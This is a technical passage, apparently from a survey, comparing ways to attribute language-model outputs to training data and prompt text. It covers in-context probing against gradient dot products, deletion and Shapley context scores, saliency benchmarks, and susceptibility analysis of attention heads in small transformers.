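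Jiao and colleagues also tested the assumption directly. They trained a fresh copy of Pythia-1B for one step on each of the roughly 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with model-written responses, and counted how many of 100 test tasks each step made easier. The published version adds Llama-3.2-3B and three other kinds of candidate data, and it uses Alpaca instructions as the test tasks for all four kinds. The table gives Spearman correlations between the rankings, first for Pythia and then for Llama.

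| Candidate data | Probing and dot product | Probing and one training step | One training step and dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.78 / 0.57 |
| Questions | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| Questions about a given text | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| Pretraining text | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

The last column stays high throughout, so the dot product is a reasonable approximation to one training step. But the assumption about prompts fails when the candidates and test tasks are of different kinds. All the correlations are statistically significant, but this means little with thousands of examples. With 25,000 pretraining sequences, even a correlation of 0.03 is nearly five standard errors from zero.

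The results for instructions are also odd. Probing should resemble the dot product because both approximate a training step, yet probing agrees better with the dot product than with the step. If the two scores were related only through the step, we would expect a correlation between them of about $0.61\times0.78=0.48$ for Pythia and 0.21 for Llama, well below the observed 0.73 and 0.54. One explanation, which Jiao and colleagues raise, is that both scores favour examples with some general quality, such as clear wording. Another is that the one-step scores are noisy. Many were close to 1, which makes their ranking less informative.

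The first version also compared the dot product with EK-FAC and found a correlation of 0.91 on Alpaca. This doesn't establish how well probing agrees with EK-FAC. Probing's correlation with the dot product was 0.73, so its correlation with EK-FAC could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.95.

### Whole rankings and single answers

A ranking used to choose training data has to meet different requirements from one used to explain a single answer. Probing scored 39% of the Alpaca examples above 0.8, and 71% of those also ranked in the top 39% by dot product. This overlap is well above the 39% expected by chance and is useful for filtering a dataset.

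Jiao and colleagues list the top five examples under each method for one task, creating an array of the first ten prime numbers. Both methods ranked an identical instruction first, but their other four examples did not overlap. Probing selected an algorithm for printing primes and instructions for generating random strings and passwords, while the dot product selected mostly sorting and searching problems. One task is only an illustration, but someone tracing the source of an answer would look at just these top few examples.

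### Fine-tuning on the selected data

In the published version, Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 700 random examples from each of several score ranges. They formed groups of the same sizes from the dot-product ranking. GPT-4 Turbo compared each fine-tuned model's answers to 805 instructions with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the fine-tuned model. The group sizes in the table come from the first version of the paper.

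| Probing score | Share of Alpaca | Chosen by probing | Chosen by dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 | 8% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Above 0.5 | 92% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Above 0.8 | 39% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Above 0.85 | 15% | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 1.5% | 51.8% | 56.0% |

Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so most of the differences between the two methods could be chance. Jiao and colleagues take the similar results as further evidence that the methods agree. But random examples from 92% of the dataset did about as well as the best selections, so two unrelated rankings could also have produced similar models.

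Both scores seem to identify poor examples, since the lowest-scoring group did worse than most of the others. The highest-scoring group also did badly, especially under probing. Examples that help with nearly every task may be too alike to make a good training set, and scoring each example separately can't reveal this.

Probing took 10 GPU-hours to score all of Alpaca with Pythia-1B, compared with 90 for the dot product. But even if probing agreed perfectly with the dot product, it would share the same weaknesses, and the dot product did poorly in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

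### How the claim narrowed

In the first version, Jiao and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, and the title states without qualification that probing approximates influence functions. The later title refers only to feasibility, and in the published paper they limit the claim to candidates that resemble the target in both task and content. They also changed a proposition about prompts and gradient steps to a hypothesis, which they say does not hold when the task types differ.

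The experiments measured content similarity with BertScore, which compares two texts using a language model's internal vectors. When candidates and targets belonged to the same type of task, probing and the dot product agreed less as the candidates' content became less similar to the targets'. When the task types differed, more similar content did not restore the agreement.

Linear regression allowed a more controlled test. A transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained on linear functions, received example input-output pairs and had to predict the output for a new input. Here the function is the task, and the direction of the input vector is the content. Probing agreed well with the dot product when both examples came from the same function and their inputs were not too different. Unlike in the language experiments, similar inputs could partly make up for a difference in function. The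 agreement broke down as the number of examples in the prompt rose towards 40, even though the evidence for implicit gradient descent is strongest in regression.

Probing depends on similarity, so it can help choose among instructions when the goal is to follow similar ones, but there is little reason to use it to trace an answer back to pretraining text.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) measures how much easier other tasks become when a candidate example is added to the prompt, and gives more weight to tasks that are less similar to the candidate. This weighting rewards examples that help beyond their own topic, but it emphasises the cases in which prompting with an example is least likely to approximate training on it.

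### Where prompts and training should differ

Even within one type of task, the two scores should diverge in some cases. The cases below follow from how prompts and training work, but no experiments seem to have tested them directly.

If the model has already learned an example, putting it in the prompt can have a much larger effect than training on it again. When the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.999, the gradient at that word's logit is only −0.001, so another training step on the word does almost nothing. The same sentence in a prompt could still greatly raise the probability of the answer to a question phrased in an unfamiliar way, because the model can copy the word from the prompt. Prior knowledge can also lower the prompt score, which could affect any method that infers a dataset's contribution from how context changes the output, such as one proposed in *Fast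 Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning* (Fotouhi, Bahadori et al.).

Other examples affect a model only through many updates. Lee and colleagues' models lost the ability to solve two-step arithmetic problems when worked examples were missing from training. A single worked example would probably not teach this skill to a model that lacks it, either in the prompt or through one gradient step. Probing and the dot product might then both give the example a low value, and neither would measure the combined effect of thousands of such examples.

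Format cues could cause the opposite error, an overestimate of an example's influence as training data. A question followed by a one-word answer shows the model what form of answer to give, and might make the correct answers to many unrelated questions more likely. A small training step on the same example would make short answers only slightly more likely. The difference is larger for a sentence such as "Answer all later questions in French", which acts as an instruction in a prompt, whereas training on it mainly makes the model better at predicting that sentence.

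### Putting the target data in the prompt

Nobody seems to have independently replicated Jiao and colleagues' correlations, but later work has tested related scores. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the procedure by putting examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt and measuring how much they lower the loss on the candidate training example. For an exchangeable Bayesian predictor, the two directions give the same score, by the symmetry derived earlier for context items and outputs.

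In practice the directions differed. Zhang and colleagues used each score to weight examples when fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged which model's responses were closer to the target answers. The reversed score beat ordinary probing in 23 of 24 comparisons, with win rates of up to 67%. This isn't a clean test of exchangeability, because the reversed score used the three most similar target examples for each candidate, while ordinary probing used one candidate for all the targets.

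Another experiment compared the reversed score with RHO-Loss, which trains a second model on the target examples instead of putting them in the prompt. The win rates ranged from 45.5% to 56.7% and averaged 49.6%. A prompt can therefore replace training for this purpose, but the two methods may have scored individual examples differently even though the final models were similar. In the main experiments, the training data also included the target examples. A model can easily predict an example that is in its prompt, so part of the benefit may have come from recognising duplicates.

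In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested how well scoring examples one at a time matches scoring them in groups. For each of 200 responses, they ranked 15 similar examples by their effect on Qwen3.5-9B when each was alone in the prompt, then by Shapley values estimated from prompts with several examples. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.66, close to the 0.73 between two halves of the Shapley estimate. Scoring examples one at a time may be enough to rank them for use in a prompt, but this comparison involved no training.

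In a separate experiment on training, they used pairs of responses for which people had marked the better one. For each pair, they measured how much similar pairs in the prompt changed the probability of the human choice, and flagged unusually large changes in either direction. During fine-tuning, the model's later updates worked against 49% to 52% of the pairs at these extremes, compared with 37% of clean pairs, so the prompt scores carried some information about training gradients. Ordinary probing, which uses each pair as the example in the prompt, was no better than random selection at finding wrong labels in this dataset.

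Song and colleagues then retrained the model without the flagged pairs. Its accuracy at predicting the human choices rose from 68.45% to 68.79%. They did one full training run on each version of the data.

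## Whether a context score identifies a cause

Deleting text from a prompt is an intervention, like withholding a drug in a clinical trial. Although nobody in a trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, we can run the same weights on the prompt with and without the text and know that nothing else differs. An exact leave-one-out score is therefore the causal effect of that deletion on the log-probability of the output, for any model, whether or not it makes Bayesian predictions.

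A context score measures the effect of deleting text from the prompt, which does not establish that the model relied on that text. A model can use a sentence whose score is close to zero if something else in the prompt would have had the same effect. A sentence can also have a high score because removing it damaged the rest of the prompt.

### Redundant evidence

In the two-coin example, five heads in a row raise the predicted probability of heads from 0.500 to 0.799. Removing any one flip lowers that probability by only 0.00175. The five effects add up to 0.0087, about 3% of the joint effect of 0.299. Someone who saw only the five scores would conclude that the flips hardly mattered, although they caused the entire change in the prediction.

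Each of the five scores is correct. After four heads, the 0.8 coin is already almost certain, so a fifth head changes little. A document in a prompt can likewise add little when other documents state the same fact, or when the model has memorised it.

This may explain why *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports poor results for deletion scores in tracing a model's claims to their sources. The paper measures this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than chance. The paper suggests that the models could often produce the same value from the remaining sources or from memory, so deleting the source that had produced a claim lowered its probability only a little.

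Leave-one-out scores can still miss a repeated fact after they are converted to shares. Trinh and colleagues adapt leave-one-out to separate what the context supplied from what the model learned in training. They discard negative scores, divide the rest by their total, and credit the context for any passage with at least an equal share. Suppose three passages score 0.01, 0.01 and 1.00 because the first two state the same fact. Only the last passage has a share of at least one third, so the rule attributes the repeated fact to training, even if it wasn't in the training data.

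Exact repetition is a special case because five copies of a sentence, unlike five flips, are arguably only one piece of evidence. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) study prompts in which a question is followed by many copies of the same assertion. They prove that the model's prediction converges to a limit as the number of copies grows, under assumptions that include an unlimited context window and a common method of encoding positions. The limit depends on the question, so repetition changes some answers and never changes others. The effect of deleting one copy must therefore shrink to zero as copies are added, even if the first copy changed the answer.

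Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions don't act as accumulating evidence. Convergence alone doesn't establish this, because the coin predictor also converges while accumulating evidence. Each head increases its odds on the 0.8 coin, but its probability of heads never exceeds 0.8.

### Removing groups and dividing credit

Removing all five heads together shows the full effect of 0.299. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures whole contexts in this way, comparing how far the model's answers are from a chosen target distribution with and without the context. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the probability of one target answer. Some contexts in the paper's tests raised that probability substantially without making the target the most likely answer, so we would miss their effect if we looked only at the top answer.

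Group removal works well if we know which items belong together. Otherwise, five items give 31 groups to try, and each extra item roughly doubles that number. Group removal also can't remove what the model has memorised. In *Cited but Unused*, removing the whole context gave an AUROC of 0.619 to 0.751, which is better than removing one source but still unreliable.

The effect of a group also depends on its position in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found that contradictory information influenced the model more at the start or end of a context than in the middle. Moving a piece of text could therefore change its score.

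Shapley values divide the joint effect without requiring us to choose a group. Adding the heads one at a time raises the prediction by 0.180, 0.085, 0.026, 0.007 and 0.002. Because the heads are symmetric, each head's Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.0599.

This corrects the impression that the flips didn't matter, but it doesn't show whether any of them could be left out. Suppose another prompt contains five numbers, and the model needs all five to calculate the answer. The probability of the answer is 0.799 with all five numbers and 0.500 if any are missing. The numbers have the same Shapley values as the heads.

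| | Five heads | Five numbers, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one item | 0.00175 | 0.299 |
| Sum of these effects, relative to the joint effect | 3% | 500% |
| Effect of adding one item to an empty prompt | 0.180 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each item | 0.0599 | 0.0599 |

Shapley values may therefore be more useful for dividing a payment among sources than for choosing which document to drop. A claim that the model relied on a particular item is safer if we also know how the model responds when that item is the only one present.

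### Damaged text and shifted positions

Removing a word from a sentence may make it ungrammatical, and the score then combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of the broken grammar. This problem doesn't arise with a list of coin flips, because removing one flip leaves another ordinary list.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares four ways of removing the words that an attribution method ranks highest: erasing them, replacing them with a placeholder, blocking attention to them, and having an editing model write substitutes. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, the first three often produced inputs that a test classified as unlike normal text, while the inputs with substitutes passed. The rankings of attribution methods were consistent when the editing model replaced the words, but differed significantly under the other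 three. Such a benchmark therefore partly measures how well an attribution method suits the way the benchmark removes text.

Rewriting part of the context instead of deleting it isn't neutral, because the new text adds information. Deleting whole sentences or documents probably disrupts the text less than deleting words, since what remains is usually grammatical. But it can leave a pronoun without its noun or an argument without its premise.

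Setting a word's keys and values to zero, like masking, avoids the shift in positions that deletion causes. The word then contributes nothing when later tokens attend to it, but it still receives a share of their attention, because a zeroed key produces an attention score of zero, which converts to a positive share. If the only other token has a score of 1, the zeroed token's share is 27%, so the attention head's output is 27% smaller than under masking, which would give the other token the full share. Zeroing also leaves intact any information from the word that other prompt tokens already contain.

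### Words with an effect but no obvious meaning

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from models' written reasoning. They counted a word as a pivot if deleting it changed the most likely next token and if the token the model had written was the most likely one either before or after the deletion. They then asked the same model whether deleting the pivot would change the next word. If the model answered no, they recorded a case of "phantom context influence".

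In one example, after Qwen-3.5-4B had written "While they are not a", the most likely continuation was "complete", with 14.4% probability. Deleting the word "and" from 17 words earlier lowered this to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely continuation, at 12.1%, although the model's answer was that "and" was irrelevant.

The experiment used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, covering school mathematics (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and academic subjects (MMLU). Depending on the benchmark, the two Qwen-3.5 models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of the pivots, and the two Gemma-3 models for 11% to 46%. The larger model in each family was no more reliable overall than the smaller one.

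These errors aren't surprising. When two words are nearly tied, a small change in their probabilities can swap their order, so predicting the swap would require knowing the probabilities very precisely. Jiang and colleagues also had three co-authors label 150 of the pivots that Qwen-3.5-4B had dismissed, with one label per word. The co-authors judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning step. This supports the view that the words carried little relevant meaning, but the co-authors were not asked to predict the effect of deleting them.

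A second test deleted words from the question and measured the change in the average log-probability of the whole response. Of the words whose deletion changed it by at least 0.1 per token, the models called 9% to 68% irrelevant. These figures are harder to interpret because the prompt asked the models whether the response used the word's value or specific meaning, and told them that words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. A model could correctly answer that "the" adds no meaning even though deleting it changes the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried a less leading prompt. The highest figure, 68% of 269 words, also fell to 29% of 17 words when they raised the threshold to 0.5.

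They then tested whether suppressing such words would improve the answers. For each question, they took the prompt word with the largest effect among those the model had labeled irrelevant, set its keys and values to zero, and ran the model again. The table shows Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Suppressed word | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| Largest effect, whatever the model's verdict | 44.2% |
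| Largest effect among words called irrelevant | 81.2% |
| Random other word called irrelevant | 75.6% |
| Smallest effect among words called irrelevant | 74.5% |

The fall to 44.2% is good evidence that large deletion effects often identify text the model needs. Jiang and colleagues think many of the words involved were numbers from the problem. The rise to 81.2% is harder to explain because the suppressed words included some from the instructions, such as "sentences" and "final". Suppressing them may have changed the length or format of the reasoning instead of removing a misleading influence. The average gain over five benchmarks was smaller, at 3.9 percentage points for this model and 1.1 to 1.5 for the other three.

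Shifted positions probably don't explain the ranking of the words. When Jiang and colleagues zeroed keys and values instead of deleting words, they selected the same word as before for at least 90% of GSM8K questions in the two models they checked. This result doesn't explain why a word like "and" matters. The word may help the model keep track of the sentence's structure, or its absence may make the text look odd. Deleting it has a real effect in either case, but calling it a reason for the answer would be misleading.

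### Scores on text that should not matter

Methods that approximate deletion can also give credit to text that had no effect. Once a prediction has settled, gradients can be small even for items that contributed to it. With all five heads in the prompt, the slope for each head is about 1% of its Shapley value. A gradient near zero could therefore mean that an item is irrelevant or that the prompt contains plenty of similar evidence.

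Integrated Gradients avoids this because its average includes the steeper slopes far from the full prompt. For the coins, raising the weights on all five heads together from 0 to 1 gives each head 0.0599, the same as its Shapley value. But in a language model, the intermediate steps use embeddings that don't correspond to any actual word, so the model has to process inputs it was never trained on.

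Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested seven methods that score input tokens. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated passage and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that went to the hidden sentence, the question and the system instructions. They averaged this ratio over different positions of the hidden sentence.

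The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B with prompts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, show the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 | Hit ratio, 4,000 | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
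| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Input × Gradient | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

TDD tracks how the predicted token distribution changes along the prompt, TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from random subsets, AtMan suppresses attention to each token, and AT2 uses deletions to learn how much weight to give each attention head. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method. Attention rollout, the seventh older method, multiplies attention matrices across layers. Its hit ratio also dropped on long prompts.

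Every method gave most of its total score to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues found that much of it went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". They describe the results on long prompts as a collapse in accuracy. That description fits the gradient methods, whose scores for relevant tokens were close to or below average, but not AT2 and TokenSHAP, which separated relevant from irrelevant tokens at least as well at 4,000 tokens as at 1,000. Their hit ratios fell because there was four times as much text, so many small errors added up to a large total. This is a serious problem when adding up scores over long passages, but less so when looking only at the highest-scoring tokens.

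The test assumes that the unrelated passage had no effect on the answer, and Zhang and colleagues didn't verify this by deleting parts of it. The passage takes up attention and determines the position of the hidden sentence, so its effect may not be exactly zero. A method can also get a perfect hit ratio by putting all its score on the question and none on the password.

Exact leave-one-out wasn't among the methods tested, but it would probably have done well. The password appears only once and the model can't have memorised it, so deleting the hidden sentence should make the answer far less likely. Because the test contains no redundant evidence, success on it wouldn't show that a method can handle such evidence.

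ABO adds a bias to the model's attention to each token. It searches for the biases that make the output most likely, with a penalty on large values, and uses them as scores. The scores come from an intervention, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as causal by construction. But the intervention shows which text could make an output more likely if the model attended to it more, and that text may not be what produced the output. In one of their examples, the prompt contained three conflicting passwords and the model preferred the first. Increasing attention to the second raised that password's probability from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer.

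A better test of ABO relied on the model's answers rather than on an assumption about which text should matter. It removed the lowest-scoring tokens from prompts that required facts from several documents. With only 5% of the tokens left, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly when ABO chose the tokens and 36.2% when AT2 did. This shows that the chosen tokens were often enough for a correct answer, but not that each one was necessary.

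### Related losses without an effect in the prompt

A per-token Bayesian influence score measures whether the losses on two words vary together as the weights change. This can happen even when neither word affects the prediction of the other, so the score is not a context score, although both link one word to another.

Suppose a model assigns the same probability, $1/(1+e^{-w})$, to "She" in one place and "elle" in another, regardless of the rest of the prompt. The single weight $w$ is 0 in the trained model, and the posterior contains two equally likely settings, 0.1 and −0.1. The loss on each word is 0.644 when $w$ is 0.1 and 0.744 when $w$ is −0.1, so the two losses have a correlation of 1 and the Bayesian influence is −0.0025. But deleting "She" from the prompt leaves the probability of "elle" at 0.5, so the context score is zero.

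The covariance between two tokens' losses can also be zero when deleting one token would strongly affect the prediction of the other. Suppose a prompt contains a random digit, 7, and later repeats it. The loss on the first 7 might depend on a weight that sets the baseline probability of each digit, while the loss on the second might depend on a weight that controls copying. If these weights vary independently in the posterior, the covariance is zero. Deleting the first 7 could still lower the probability of the second from 0.9 to 0.1, which is a context score of 2.20.

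Another difference is that a later word in a prompt can't affect the prediction of an earlier one, whereas the correlations that Kreer and colleagues report are the same in both directions.

The Bayesian score has its own causal interpretation, but it concerns a change to a word's importance weight in training, with the prompt's text unchanged. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) rightly interprets the correlation only as a tendency of two losses to fall together under small changes to the model's weights. The paper compares original and rewritten training responses using the same checkpoint and the same weight samples, and it doesn't compare values across checkpoints because the local posterior changes between them.

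Even a strong correlation doesn't prove that the two predictions depend on the same weights. They might depend on separate weights that vary together in the posterior because the rest of the training data constrains them jointly. Telling these cases apart would require measuring or changing particular parts of the network.

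## From influence scores to parts of the network

Influence scores and context scores connect an input to an output without identifying the parts of the network involved. Two networks can have identical scores of both kinds and still compute the output using different internal mechanisms.

### Same scores, different routes

Suppose a network has two attention heads, A and B, which can copy "London" from a false sentence in the prompt. Each head has two weights, and their product is the head's contribution. Together, the contributions determine how far the logit of "London" exceeds the logit of "Warsaw":

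$$m = a_1a_2 + b_1b_2$$

If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "London" is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Without the false sentence, $m$ is 0.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of head A | 2 and 2 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Weights of head B | 0 and 0 | 1.41 and 1.41 |
| Probability of "London" | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| After deleting the false sentence | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After removing head A | 0.500 | 0.881 |
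| After removing head B | 0.982 | 0.881 |

The false sentence has a context score of 0.675 in both networks, even though head A does all the computation in network 1 and the heads share it in network 2.

The Bayesian influence scores are also the same if all the losses depend on the weights only through $m$. Rotating the pairs $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$ by 45 degrees turns the weights of network 1 into those of network 2. This rotation changes neither $m$ nor the distance from the trained weights, so the two local posteriors are rotated copies of each other and give the same covariances.

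Removing a head shows the difference, and so does varying one head's weights while the other's stay fixed. If each weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of $m$ in network 1 is 0.0801 when head A varies and 0.0001 when head B varies. In network 2, the variance is 0.0401 whichever head varies.

### How a component responds to new data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use this kind of restricted variation to connect data with parts of a network. They define the susceptibility of a component $C$, such as an attention head, in three steps:

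1. Freeze all the weights outside $C$ at their trained values. The observable is $\phi_C(w)=L(w)-L(w^*)$, the rise in the average training loss $L$ when only the weights in $C$ vary.
2. Replace a fraction $h$ of the training distribution with other text, such as legal documents. If the average loss on that text is $L'$, the new training loss is $(1-h)L+hL'$.
3. Find the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi_C$ changes as $h$ increases from zero, and divide it by $n\kappa$, the factor that multiplies the average loss in the local posterior.

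Differentiating the posterior brings down a factor of $-n\kappa(L'-L)$. The rest of the derivation is the same as for the Bayesian influence function and gives

$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\kappa}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\;L'-L).$$

The Bayesian influence function has the same form. Its change in data is extra weight on one example, and its observable is usually the loss on a query. A susceptibility instead describes how the data would affect one part of the network.

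The new text can also be a single token $y$ in a context $x$. With $\ell_{xy}$ as the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi_C(x,y) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L).$$

Averaging the per-token susceptibilities over a text should give the susceptibility for the whole text. Baker and colleagues checked this for every attention head in a small model. They used mixtures with 10% new text, so the per-token averages should have been ten times the mixture values. The slope of the averages against the mixture values was 9.79, and the correlation was 0.958.

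### Reading the sign

Suppose four equally likely settings of a head's weights raise the average training loss by 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Across these settings, the loss on "cat" in some context rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 1.1, while the loss on "dog" falls in equal steps from 1.1 to 0.5. The per-token susceptibility is −0.0045 for "cat" and +0.0055 for "dog".

The negative value means that changing the head in ways that damage the model also makes "cat" less likely, so the trained head seems to support that prediction. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". They call the positive case "suppression", because damaging the head makes "dog" more likely.

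The published estimator complicates this reading. It takes the average of $\phi_C$ from samples in which only the component's weights vary, but multiplies it by an average of $\ell_{xy}-L$ from samples in which all the weights vary. The result can be rearranged as

$$-\mathrm{Cov}_C(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L) + \mathbb{E}_C[\phi_C]\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{xy}-L]-\mathbb{E}_C[\ell_{xy}-L]\Big),$$

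where the subscripts show which weights vary. Only the covariance has the simple interpretation. The other term depends partly on how sensitive the token is to disturbances anywhere in the network.

This term can reverse the sign of the estimate. In the example, the average of $\phi_C$ is 0.03. If disturbing all the weights raises the loss on "cat", relative to the average loss, by 0.5 more than disturbing this head does, the extra term is 0.015. The estimate for "cat" then becomes +0.0105, although the head still supports the prediction.

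Differences between heads on the same token should be more reliable than the sign of one value, because the heads share much of the extra term. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) note that one model's raw susceptibilities to repeated word pairs are positive in all heads, including those that predict such repetitions. The heads differ in the size of these values.

### The response matrix of a small transformer

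Baker and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no multilayer perceptrons. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen kinds of text, including code, patents and emails, and estimated the susceptibility of every head to every token. They put these values in a response matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head.

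They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation, separately for each layer.

| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Main contrast in the text | Main contrast between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | None |
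| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated pairs against word endings | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against other text | Mostly bracket-matching heads against the others |

Three components capture at least 97.9% of the variance in each layer, so the matrix has a low effective rank. Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. The extra term in their estimator may also contribute to this component. Word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets are often easy to predict, so disturbing the whole network could raise their losses sharply and shift the values for all heads in the same direction. Recomputing the matrix from the covariance alone would test this.

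The second component is more informative about the network's structure. An induction head predicts that a pair of tokens will repeat. If "wavelength" consists of two tokens and appeared earlier, the head can predict the second token when the first appears again. It relies on heads in the previous layer, which record the token before each position. In 2024, George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues identified this circuit in the same model using ablation, which removes a head's contribution. They also found six "multigram heads" in layer 1, which mainly predict common phrases.

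The second component has one sign for all the induction-circuit heads and the opposite sign for the remaining heads, including the multigram heads. If every pattern containing both signs were equally likely, a perfect match in one layer would happen by chance about once in 127 tries. Baker and colleagues found the same separation in all four copies of the model they trained from different random seeds. This is good evidence that the second component reflects real structure, although it accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in layer 1.

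The agreement with ablation didn't extend to individual tokens. For two heads and two kinds of text, Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss after they set the head's output to zero, and found negligible correlations. They also multiplied each head's output matrix by the matrix that produces the logits, which gives the head's direct effect on each token. These direct effects explained almost none of the variation in average susceptibility.

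Baker and colleagues count the low correlation with ablation as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information. The low correlation also means a token's susceptibility can't be used to estimate how much the head matters to that prediction. The two measures would disagree somewhat even with perfect sampling. Suppose the margin in the two-head example were $m=a+b$, with $a=4$ and $b=0$. Changing either weight slightly would have the same effect on the losses, so the heads would have equal susceptibilities, but removing A would eliminate the whole margin and removing B would change nothing. Sampling error could add to the disagreement, since the per-token estimates used four chains of only 100 draws each.

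### Clusters and modes

With more heads, each token has a longer list of susceptibilities, which can distinguish finer patterns. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. They first subtracted each token's average across heads, which should remove much of any term that all heads share. They then linked tokens with similar lists and searched for clusters with many internal links and few links to other tokens.

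The search found 510 clusters. Some separated identical tokens by function, such as an asterisk used for multiplication and one used for formatting. Others grouped different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels, which the researchers then reviewed. In a random sample of 30 clusters, they judged that most had one theme that fitted more than 90% of the tokens.

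Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory of modes. They treat the probabilities of the next token as a matrix with a row for each context and a column for each token. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across continuations. Suppose there are only two contexts and two continuations, a capitalised word and a line break:

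| | Capitalised word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Context 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

One mode, with strength 1, represents what the rows have in common, and the other, with strength 0.8, represents the contrast between them. The capitalised word in context 1 and the line break in context 2 both score +0.5 on the contrast because each is the expected continuation. The two unexpected continuations score −0.5.

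If $s_{\alpha\beta}(x,y)$ is the product of the context's score on mode $\alpha$ and the token's score on mode $\beta$, the list of susceptibilities for a token is

$$\chi(x,y) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(x,y)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

Here $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the network's response to a pair of modes, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average susceptibility zero. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their scores $s_{\alpha\beta}$ are similar, and so are their susceptibilities. Tokens can also have similar susceptibilities if they differ only in a pattern the network hasn't learned.

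The equation follows from the linearity of covariance and would hold for any complete set of perpendicular patterns, so it doesn't show that modes are the right way to describe the clusters. The idea that a cluster forms around one dominant mode is a further hypothesis, and it is hard to test because nobody knows the true next-token probabilities for natural text.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features can be active on one token but their method puts each token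 in at most one cluster.

The clusters also stayed together when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that the clusters are not specific to one small network. But patterns that many models share may reflect their shared training text more than how any one model works. Neither comparison tests whether the model uses a particular head to predict the tokens in a cluster, which would require changing the head.

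### Choosing data to change the network

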